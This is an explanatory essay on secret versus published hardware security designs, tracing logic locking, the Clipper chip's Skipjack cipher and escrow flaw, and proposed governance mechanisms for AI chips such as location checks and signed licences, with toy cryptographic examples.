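Logic locking makes a circuit's correct operation depend on a key, a secret number stored on the chip. The designer inserts extra XOR and XNOR gates into the wiring, each with one input from the key. An XOR gate passes its signal unchanged if its key bit is 0, and an XNOR gate does so if its bit is 1. With a wrong key, some signals arrive inverted and the circuit malfunctions. Design software then merges the added gates with their neighbours, so that an attacker can no longer simply read the key bit from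 the type of gate. The main purpose is to keep a factory from copying a design, since the factory receives the layout but not the key.

Efe and colleagues tested LOCA against these defences. LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs when the circuit had been rearranged without changing its function. Locking prevented LOCA from recovering the original design, because it could only prove what the circuit does for an unspecified key. But when the researchers asked a GPT model to guess the keys of six locked circuits, it was right in 69 of 120 attempts. The keys had eight or 16 bits, so random guessing would almost never have done this well, and the merged gates evidently still contained plenty of clues to them.

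To model camouflage, the researchers also gave each type of gate in a 43-gate circuit a false label. An attacker who knew how the defender had processed the circuit would still have 379 possible interpretations. They tried nine of these, and the true one produced the shortest code, but by too small a margin to confirm that it was correct.

The attacker in these tests had no working chip. That is realistic for a dishonest factory before a product goes on sale, but anyone who wants the cipher in a bus card can buy the card. With enough control over a working chip, an attacker could in the best case narrow 379 interpretations to one with nine yes-or-no tests, and could check a guessed locking key in the same way. In the basic form of locking, the placement of the XOR and XNOR gates determines the correct key, so every chip of that design has the same key and a buyer who finds it can unlock them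 all.

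## The Clipper chip: a classified cipher in government-mandated hardware

The makers of cards, phones and car keys kept their ciphers secret to protect their products. In 1993 the US government put a classified cipher into a chip called Clipper, which also had to enforce a rule that police with legal authorisation must be able to decrypt its users' calls. Clipper is the closest historical precedent for enforcement mechanisms in AI chips that would rely on a secret design.

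The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher, Skipjack, which encrypts 64-bit blocks with an 80-bit key. Mykotronx designed the chip, which cost $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone encryptor that used DES. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the encryptor to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy many of the devices, at over $1,000 each.

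No law required anyone to use the chip, and the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made it voluntary even for federal agencies. But the government dictated what a Clipper device had to contain, and it pressured manufacturers through export rules that restricted strong encryption unless it included police access.

### A copy of the key in every call

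Each chip had its own 80-bit unit key. Two agencies, called escrow agents, each held a number, and XORing the two numbers gave the unit key. In a four-bit example, if one agent holds 1011 and the other 0110, the unit key is 1101. Neither agent could learn anything about the unit key from its own number alone.

Each call also had a session key, which encrypted the conversation. Before the chips would decrypt anything, they had to exchange a 128-bit law enforcement access field:

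| Part of the field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 | Lets the police decrypt the call |
| Chip's serial number | 32 | Identifies the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 | Lets the receiving chip check the field |

The chip encrypted the whole field with a family key, which was the same in all compatible devices. To listen to a call, the police would record it, decrypt the field with the family key and send the serial number to the escrow agents. Combining the agents' two numbers would give the unit key, which would decrypt the session key.

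### Why the cipher was classified

The government allowed five outside experts to examine Skipjack. In their *SKIPJACK Review*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) gave two reasons for keeping the cipher secret. Anyone who knew it could build devices that worked with genuine ones without producing a proper access field. Analysts might also learn from it design techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified information.

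Neither reason for classifying Skipjack was that publishing it would make it easier to break. Brickell and colleagues assessed its strength against an attacker who knew the full design. Skipjack therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle for keeping calls private, but police access depended on keeping the design secret.

NIST gave the first reason in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994): "A classified algorithm is essential to the effectiveness of the key escrow solution." It also said the standard required hardware because nobody had found a reliable way to stop users from removing the access feature from software, which is easy to change.

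Keeping the cipher secret stopped people from building devices that worked with ordinary Clipper phones but gave police no access. It could not stop them from encrypting their calls in other ways, and programs such as Nautilus and PGPfone soon offered strong encryption without police access. Preventing compatible devices would have mattered if Clipper had become common, as the government hoped, but AT&T was the only company to make a full product.

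Knowing Skipjack would not have been enough to build such a device, because the phone at the other end also checked for a valid access field. To create one directly, the builder needed the family key and the classified method. Like the hidden key in Fudan's Mifare-compatible cards, the family key was as hard to replace as a secret algorithm.

### Links set after manufacture

Under the standard, a Clipper device had to be "highly resistant to reverse engineering", but NIST did not specify how to achieve or measure this resistance. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the factory made Mykotronx's chip from an unclassified pattern containing fusible links, tiny connections that were set later to create both the cipher and the chip's long-term key.

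In the toy register, the factory could connect all four bits to the feedback circuit through such links, and a trusted contractor could later activate only the links from a and d. A photograph of an unprogrammed chip would then show a register but not its feedback rule. An analyst with a programmed chip would have to determine the state of each link, and the designers used amorphous silicon for the links to make this difficult under a microscope. They also scattered oscillators over the chip's surface to interfere with electromagnetic measurements.

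These measures were much stronger than anything in the Mifare Classic, but the government did not expect them to last indefinitely. In its February 1994 notice, NIST cited estimates that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to recover the chip's design. The study behind the estimates was still under way. If the estimates were right, a laboratory that started then could have had the design by early 1998.

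Someone may have recovered Skipjack much sooner. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn wrote that they were "reliably informed" that at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered Clipper shortly after its launch. They did not name the company or their informant, or say whether the company had recovered the whole cipher, so their report is weak evidence that anyone read Skipjack from the silicon. But they had also studied published electron microscope pictures of the links and concluded that reading the cipher from the chip was possible with enough effort.

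The public first saw Skipjack's design when the government released it in 1998, but a chipmaker or foreign intelligence service that had it earlier would probably have kept quiet. In 2009 the security researcher Travis Goodspeed published a detailed photograph of the opened chip. Crypto Museum says the photograph shows how easily the package can be opened, but does not report that anyone reconstructed Skipjack from it.

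### A checksum that was too short

Blaze found a way around the police access without opening a chip. The NSA had given him samples of a computer card, later called Fortezza, whose chip included all of Clipper's functions, and had agreed to let him publish his results. He wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a usable access field.

The receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key, the most important part of the field, was genuine. Blaze's experiments showed that the chip relied entirely on the checksum, which had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. Someone with a genuine chip could use trial and error to find a false field that passed the check. A modified device could then exchange encrypted messages with genuine devices while sending a field that was useless to the police.

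Blaze did not need to know Skipjack, the family key or the checksum formula, because a genuine chip would accept or reject each guess. A longer checksum would have made guessing much harder. If trying every 16-bit value took an hour, trying every 32-bit value would take about seven and a half years. But the three parts of the field exactly filled two of Skipjack's 64-bit blocks, so a longer checksum would have required a longer field or a shorter serial number.

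After Blaze's draft became public, NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective of providing secure communications and allowing lawful wiretaps. That was true for people who used their phones as sold. But the government classified Skipjack to stop people from building devices without police access, and those same people could use Blaze's method.

Outsiders recovered the Mifare Classic's secret cipher, Crypto-1, and found it weak. The Clipper chip's cipher, Skipjack, was much stronger, and no outsider had published its design, but users could still evade the key escrow requirement it was supposed to help enforce.

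Clipper was defunct by 1996, but it is less clear how much the flaw contributed to its failure. Anderson and Kuhn credited attacks of this kind with discrediting the chip. Blaze thought his paper might have hastened Clipper's end, but he also thought the scheme would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target, and encryption in software was becoming almost free while Clipper required special hardware.

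### Publication and public analysis

The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, along with the method Fortezza used to exchange keys. In *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), the Department of Defense said companies could now make affordable software and smartcards that worked with Fortezza. The department was building an email system for two million computers, and giving every user a card and a reader had proved too expensive. One supplier expected software to cut the cost to a fifth, according to Nextgov's *NSA to declassify two security algorithms* (1998).

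The NSA told the same publication that running a program exposes its algorithm, so there was "no point" in keeping Skipjack classified once it was in software. Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that the email system could not use any other cipher, so without enough working hardware the NSA had to choose between putting Skipjack in software and turning encryption off. He thought the official explanation made "a virtue out of necessity". By then, the failure of Clipper had also removed the main reason for secrecy.

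In *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) date their first analysis to 25 June, the day after Skipjack's release. By 2 July they could break a version that lacked only three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations. The attack needed about 500 chosen messages and took a few seconds on a personal computer. In *Initial Observations on Skipjack*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1999) concluded that the cipher did not have a large margin of safety.

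Skipjack scrambles each block in 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, found an attack on a version with one round fewer. It uses the fact that the cipher divides its 64-bit block into four 16-bit words and mixes some of them slowly:

- Take two blocks that differ only in the second word at the start of round 5. After 12 rounds, their fourth words are still identical.
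- Now take two blocks that differ only in the first word after round 28, and run the cipher backwards for 12 rounds. Their fourth words must be different.
- Both calculations end after round 16, where the fourth words cannot be both identical and different. A pair of the first kind therefore never becomes a pair of the second kind, whatever the key.

The rounds before and after these 24 depend on the key. If a guessed key implies that a recorded pair made the impossible change, the guess is wrong and the attacker can discard it. The attacker eliminates about seven-eighths of the keys this way and tries the rest, for a total of about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, a quarter of the number needed to try every key. The attack also needs at least 17 billion chosen messages and about 2.3 million terabytes of memory, so it is not practical. Against the full 32 rounds, it would be slower than trying every key.

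A small change can ruin a good cipher, so an attack on a variant does not prove that the original is weak. But a successful attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds left little safety margin against better methods. Schneier called the design apparently sound but "very fragile". *Advanced differential-style cryptanalysis of the NSA's skipjack block cipher* (Kim and Phan, 2009) improved on earlier attacks that assume an attacker can compare encryptions under several related keys, a condition that is harder to arrange in practice.

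Brickell and colleagues calculated in 1993 that it would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack by brute force cost as little as breaking DES did then. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, and they assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, searching all Skipjack keys would cost as much in 2034 as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES search did in 1998.

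### Closed review as a middle way

The 1993 review was meant to reassure the public about Skipjack without publishing the cipher. NIST invited 11 experts, who had to obtain security clearances, and six declined. The other five met for three days in June and three in July, and did their own work in between. The NSA gave them the complete design and the designer's reasons for each feature, which analysts in 1998 had to infer. It also described the work of dozens of its own evaluators, many of whom had spent at least a year trying to break the cipher.

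The reviewers saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and the attacks by Biham and his colleagues did not contradict them. This is good evidence that closed review can reach a correct answer, although that answer probably owes more to the NSA's long internal evaluation than to five weeks of outside work. The reviewers said a full evaluation would require many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran tests on an NSA computer with help from NSA programmers. One reviewer, David Maher, worked for AT&T on the phone that used the chip.

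None of this makes their conclusion wrong, but readers had to trust it because they could not repeat the work. The report also did not mention the small margin of safety that outsiders found within eight days of the cipher's publication. The reviewers may have missed it, or noticed it and considered it unimportant or too revealing to discuss.

The review did not settle the public debate either. NIST proposed the standard two days after the report's date, and 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals still objected to the secret algorithm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected most of the comments from industry and individuals, so they do not represent public opinion. Still, many informed critics were evidently not reassured.

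A more serious limitation was that the July report covered only the cipher and left the escrow system, parts of which were still being designed, to a later report. Blaze found his flaw in the access field, the part that enforced the rule. When a company asked NIST to include even a general description of the field in the standard, NIST replied that this would serve no purpose because users did not need the details.

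The NSA also tried another compromise between secrecy and publication when it gave Blaze a working card and let him publish. He knew much less about the design than the five reviewers, but he could choose his own question and test the mechanism directly. Experiments from outside can still miss flaws that are obvious in a design document. Reviewers with the documents, working devices and an explicit assignment to defeat the police access would have had a better chance of finding the weak checksum before NIST approved the standard.

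## Secret or published designs for mechanisms in AI chips

The US government designed Clipper to enforce a rule whether or not the phone's owner agreed. Researchers and lawmakers now want similar mechanisms in AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. Such governance hardware would report or restrict what a chip does, even against its owner's wishes. The immediate reason is smuggling, since the United States limits exports of the best AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, has acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with his company's chips into China.

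### Location, usage and licences

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report by the AI policy institute IAPS, divides what a regulator may want to know about a chip into where it is, who has it and what they use it for. Location has received the most political attention. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the most feasible methods were physical inspections and "ping-based" checks.

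In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, making the chip look farther away, but can't make it travel faster than light. Real networks add delays, and CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

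Other mechanisms would monitor or restrict what the chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists counting the calculations in a training run, limiting the size of the dataset and requiring a licence to use the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a limit on how many chips an owner can connect to each other, since training a large model takes many chips.

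| Function | What the chip does | What must stay secret | What can be public but must not be altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Signs a reply to a timed message | The chip's signing key | Positions of the servers |
| Usage report | Counts calculations and signs the total | The chip's signing key; the owner's data and model | The counting rule |
| Licence | Runs only with a valid authorisation | The licensing authority's signing key, which is never on the chip | The authority's public key |
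| Cluster limit | Connects only to approved chips | Each chip's key | The list of approved chips |

The keys and the owner's data must be secret, but none of the functions needs a secret algorithm, protocol or circuit layout. If each chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one key can imitate only one chip, and the regulator can remove that chip from its list.

Key extraction is still a serious threat to location checks. A smuggler with the key of a chip in China could place an ordinary computer near the server that the chip is supposed to answer, and have that computer sign the replies. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each graphics processor (GPU, the most common type of AI chip) by its measurable physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Their method leaves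 no stored key for a thief to copy, but it would fail in much the same way if someone learned to imitate a chip's peculiarities quickly enough.

### A licence check with nothing hidden

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed building governance mechanisms into AI chips so that a software update could implement a change in export rules. One such mechanism is an operating licence that the owner must renew periodically. A small example shows how much of the licence mechanism's design the maker could publish.

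The example uses RSA, an old signature method, because the arithmetic fits on paper. The licensing authority chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and a second number, also 3, as its public key, and every chip stores a copy. Its private key is 7, because multiplying 7 by the second number gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The authority can calculate the private key because it knows the primes.

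1. Chip number 5 draws a random nonce, 12, and sends both numbers to the authority.
2. The authority decides to allow 100 hours of use. It reduces the whole licence to one number by adding the parts, 5 + 12 + 100 = 117, and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 18.
3. It raises 18 to the seventh power and again takes the remainder after division by 33. The result, 6, is the signature.
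4. The chip raises 6 to the third power, which gives 216, or 18 after division by 33. It adds up the parts of the licence itself, also gets 18, and runs for 100 hours.

The owner might try to get more out of this licence by changing it or reusing it:

| Attempt | Number the chip expects | Number the signature gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 18 | 18 | Accepted |
| Change 100 hours to 200 | 19 | 18 | Rejected |
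| Reuse it later, when the nonce is 20 | 26 | 18 | Rejected |
| Use it on chip number 6 | 19 | 18 | Rejected |

Suppose the owner has the complete design, has photographed every layer and has read every memory cell. They know the chip's number, the public key and the rule for adding up the licence. To forge a licence they still need the 7, which isn't on the chip. With numbers this small, anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and calculate the 7 from them. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long, which should make that calculation infeasible. It also replaces the addition with a hash function, so that two licences practically never reduce to the same number.

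The AI chip holds only what it needs to check messages. The Mifare Classic couldn't work this way because the card and reader shared a key, so any device that could check a message could also forge one.

The attacker's remaining option is to alter the chip. They could replace the stored public key with their own, cut the wire that stops the chip when a licence runs out, or freeze the counter of hours. They could also try to make the nonce repeat. If the chip drew the same nonce after every restart, as the Mifare Classic often did, an owner could reuse one licence forever. Public reviewers would probably catch a repeating nonce early, but they can't prevent physical tampering.

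*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each of which checks for current authorisation, because a firmware check, though quicker to introduce, could have a single point of failure. Suppose a chip has 5,000 blocks and an attacker with an ion beam needs ten minutes to disable one. Disabling them all would take 833 hours, or about five weeks of machine time. A published layout would show the attacker where to cut, but they would have to repeat the work on the next chip.

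### How open the proposals are

The most detailed and most open proposal is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, calls for the system to be fully open source. The companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), compares ways to build it, from firmware and software changes to new circuits on the chip itself.

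This openness follows from FlexHEG's purpose. Its proponents want countries that distrust each other to be able to rely on it, and they want to change the rules without replacing the hardware. They also expect it to withstand sophisticated physical tampering, or at least to leave a chip useless after tampering. Keeping the design secret would add little to a seal that achieved this, but nobody has yet shown that such a seal can be built for an AI chip and withstand attacks by a well-funded laboratory.

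The research organisation RAND proposed two narrower mechanisms in 2024, neither of which needs a secret algorithm. One is a licence that an owner can renew without connecting the chip to the internet, and the other restricts a chip to communicating with a fixed set of other chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing both alongside FlexHEG, partly to reduce risk sooner.

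Existing products are much less open than these plans. NVIDIA already sells GPUs with confidential computing, a feature that protects data and programs from the machine's operator, and governance mechanisms could reuse some of its parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of this feature, found that its proprietary components, lack of public specifications and complexity make it hard to verify thoroughly. The researchers had to work out how the system operates before they could assess it, as Nohl's team did with the Mifare Classic.

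### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic location checks through a server, and requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

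The bill is close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The chip bill would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

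That wording gives the department a lot of discretion. Newsroom America lists inspections of facilities, statements by companies and ping-based signals as ways to comply, and only the last would need a mechanism that could withstand a dishonest owner. CSET recommended letting companies try different methods before the government chooses one, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The department could require publication of whichever method it picks, which would be much easier before companies have built their systems.

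NVIDIA has acted before the law required it to. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

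According to NVIDIA's technical description, the identity check begins when a program on the customer's computer, called the agent, asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key whose authority comes from NVIDIA. The agent sends the signed measurements to an NVIDIA server, which compares them with the values the company expects and returns a pass or a fail.

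Only part of this is open to inspection. NVIDIA published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, and *Fleet Intelligence agent*, the software's public listing, shows that this includes the attestation code, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Owners can therefore check what data the agent sends from their computer. The published code doesn't include the firmware or circuit designs behind the measurements, and NVIDIA's server decides which measurements pass. A foreign government therefore couldn't tell from the agent's code whether the chip does anything else.

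The description also covers location in much less detail than identity. It mentions grouping machines by the site the customer declared at enrollment, but it doesn't mention a timed ping. The signed identity check is available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it can't confirm the identity of older Hopper chips. A smuggler can also leave the agent off, and NVIDIA or an auditor would then have to notice the missing report and send somebody to look. The software is therefore more useful for generating leads than for preventing smuggling, and generating leads doesn't require a secret design.

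### What secrecy would buy

Secrecy is in some ways better suited to an AI chip than to a bus card. The Mifare Classic remained in use for decades, but newer AI chips overtake older ones within a few years, so a secret design that delayed an attacker for three years could protect the chip for most of the time it is worth smuggling. An AI chip's circuits are also far denser, so reading them would cost more and take longer. But an attacker can start work on the first unit sold, and makers tend to reuse parts of a design in the next generation, so the second chip would probably take less time than the first.

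The cost of recovering a secret design is a weaker argument for secrecy, because the attacker pays it only once. NIST's upper estimate for recovering Clipper's design was $4 million. If a state spent that much to run 10,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each, it would pay $400 per chip, or just over 1% of the price. If an AI chip's design cost ten times as much to recover, that would still be only $4,000 per chip, and less if the state smuggled more. A seal that cost $4,000 to defeat on each chip would be equally expensive for the first 10,000, but its cost per chip would not fall as the state smuggled more. A maker with a limited budget for protection should therefore spend it on measures that the attacker has to defeat again on each chip.

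Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. A maker can publish the design of a licence check without publishing the rest of the GPU, which contains most of the commercially valuable engineering. But reviewers also have to know that the chip can't do useful work by bypassing the check, so they need to see at least how the check connects to the rest of the chip.

Secrecy can also be one defense among several. The physical layout seems the most defensible thing to keep secret, because knowing where a wire runs greatly helps someone who wants to cut it but is of little use to a cryptographer looking for a mistake in the protocol. A maker could publish the algorithms, protocol and source code, and show the layout only to accredited inspectors.

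The case against secrecy is much stronger for the algorithms and protocol. One recovery would expose every chip of that design, and the maker could not recall them, because an owner who wants to escape the rule has no reason to return a chip. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because engineers at several companies would need the specifications to build servers, firmware and repair tools. Megamos Crypto, for example, became public through a locksmith's tool.

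Mistakes would also last longer in a secret design, because independent defenders would mostly start studying it after attackers do. Clipper's closed review did not cover the part with the flaw, and a governance mechanism has even more parts that could go wrong, including a counter, a random number generator, a protocol and an update system. Attackers will have years to study all of them.

### A denial that nobody could check

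In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. When it introduced its monitoring software, which was then still optional, it repeated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

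The episode isn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and the Chinese government had an interest in steering buyers towards domestic chips. But NVIDIA could offer little assurance beyond its word, because its customers could not inspect the whole design. Even an honest company can't prove to someone who is allowed to see only part of a chip that it has no hidden function.

A licence mechanism is a kind of kill switch, so the maker could no longer reassure a foreign buyer by saying that the chip has none. It would have to show that the mechanism stops the chip only under the agreed conditions, and the buyer would need the design to verify this.

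Even if the design is published, the factory might have built something else, so an inspector could compare a sample of chips with the published files. If 1% of the chips contained a hidden circuit, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. If every chip had the circuit, a sample of one would be enough. Both figures assume that the inspectors recognise the change when they see it. The Bochum team missed three of 40 changes at 28 nm, and AI chips have much finer features. Camouflaged gates would make changes even harder to detect.

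How much it matters whether a design is secret depends on who has to accept the mechanism. The United States doesn't need China's trust to enforce an export ban, because it can refuse to sell to any buyer who won't accept its conditions. But it needs customers in other countries to keep buying American chips, and CNAS warned in 2024 that far-reaching controls could push American firms out of chip supply chains. In a treaty between rivals, a mechanism that one side can't inspect would be close to useless, because each government would have to accept that the other side's chips report accurately and that its own chips contain no hidden way to spy on or disable them.

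### When the mathematics fails

A published design still depends on the mathematics behind its signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and based on different mathematics.

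The cryptography that protects the internet is overwhelmingly public, and years of open study had not revealed these flaws, so publication doesn't guarantee security. But this is a weak argument for secret designs, because keeping an algorithm secret would not have removed a flaw in its mathematics. Once somebody recovered the algorithm, they could give it to the same AI models, and a design that few people had examined would probably fare worse than one that thousands had tried to break.

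Publishing a design can let researchers find its flaws before anyone builds it into chips. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack was extremely easy to verify, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone could run the code. If a chipmaker had kept HAWK secret and built it into a million processors, the flaw would have been discovered only after the processors were sold, if at all.

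Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the December findings by planning to replace the algorithms sooner, moving their switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for everyone to speed up. Anthropic and OpenAI could replace the algorithms because most of the affected cryptography runs as software and a public process had already produced replacements.

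They are also keeping secret how the attacks work. Unlike hiding a design, this secrecy can end once people have switched away from the affected algorithms. If those algorithms were built into the fixed circuits of governance hardware, the attacks would have to stay secret until the last chip was retired, and researchers elsewhere could find them in the meantime. The December findings are therefore a reason to make algorithms replaceable, but give little support for keeping them secret.

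Making an algorithm replaceable is harder in governance hardware than on a web server because the chip's owner may want the replacement to fail. In the licence example, suppose a new method lets attackers calculate the 7 from 33 and 3. The authority would want to send every chip an update with a different signature method. But if the chip checks updates with the same broken method, attackers can also sign an update, which could remove the licence check.

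Updates therefore need a signature that uses separate mathematics. One option relies only on a hash function. To sign a bit, the authority first picks two random secret numbers and stores their hashes in the chip. Later it reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1, and the chip hashes that number and checks the result against the stored hash. An attacker would have to reverse the hash function to forge a signature. Each pair works only once and the signatures are long, but this is acceptable because updates are rare. NIST has standardised a more practical scheme based on the same idea. The chip also needs a version counter that can only go up, or an owner could reinstall the old software with the broken algorithm.

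An owner may also refuse every update. The authority can put an expiry date on the old method, after which a chip without the update stops accepting licences, but attackers could still forge licences until that date. A chip would depend less on these measures if it required two signatures on every licence from the start, based on different mathematics, because a forger would have to break both.

Whoever can replace the algorithm can usually replace the rule as well. For an owner in another country, an update system under American control is more worrying than a fixed circuit, even if all the code is public. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions that using a chip could require cryptographic approval from several parties, and updates could require the same. If two governments each held a signing key, the chip would install only updates signed by both. Either government could then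 block a change it disliked, including the urgent replacement of a broken algorithm.
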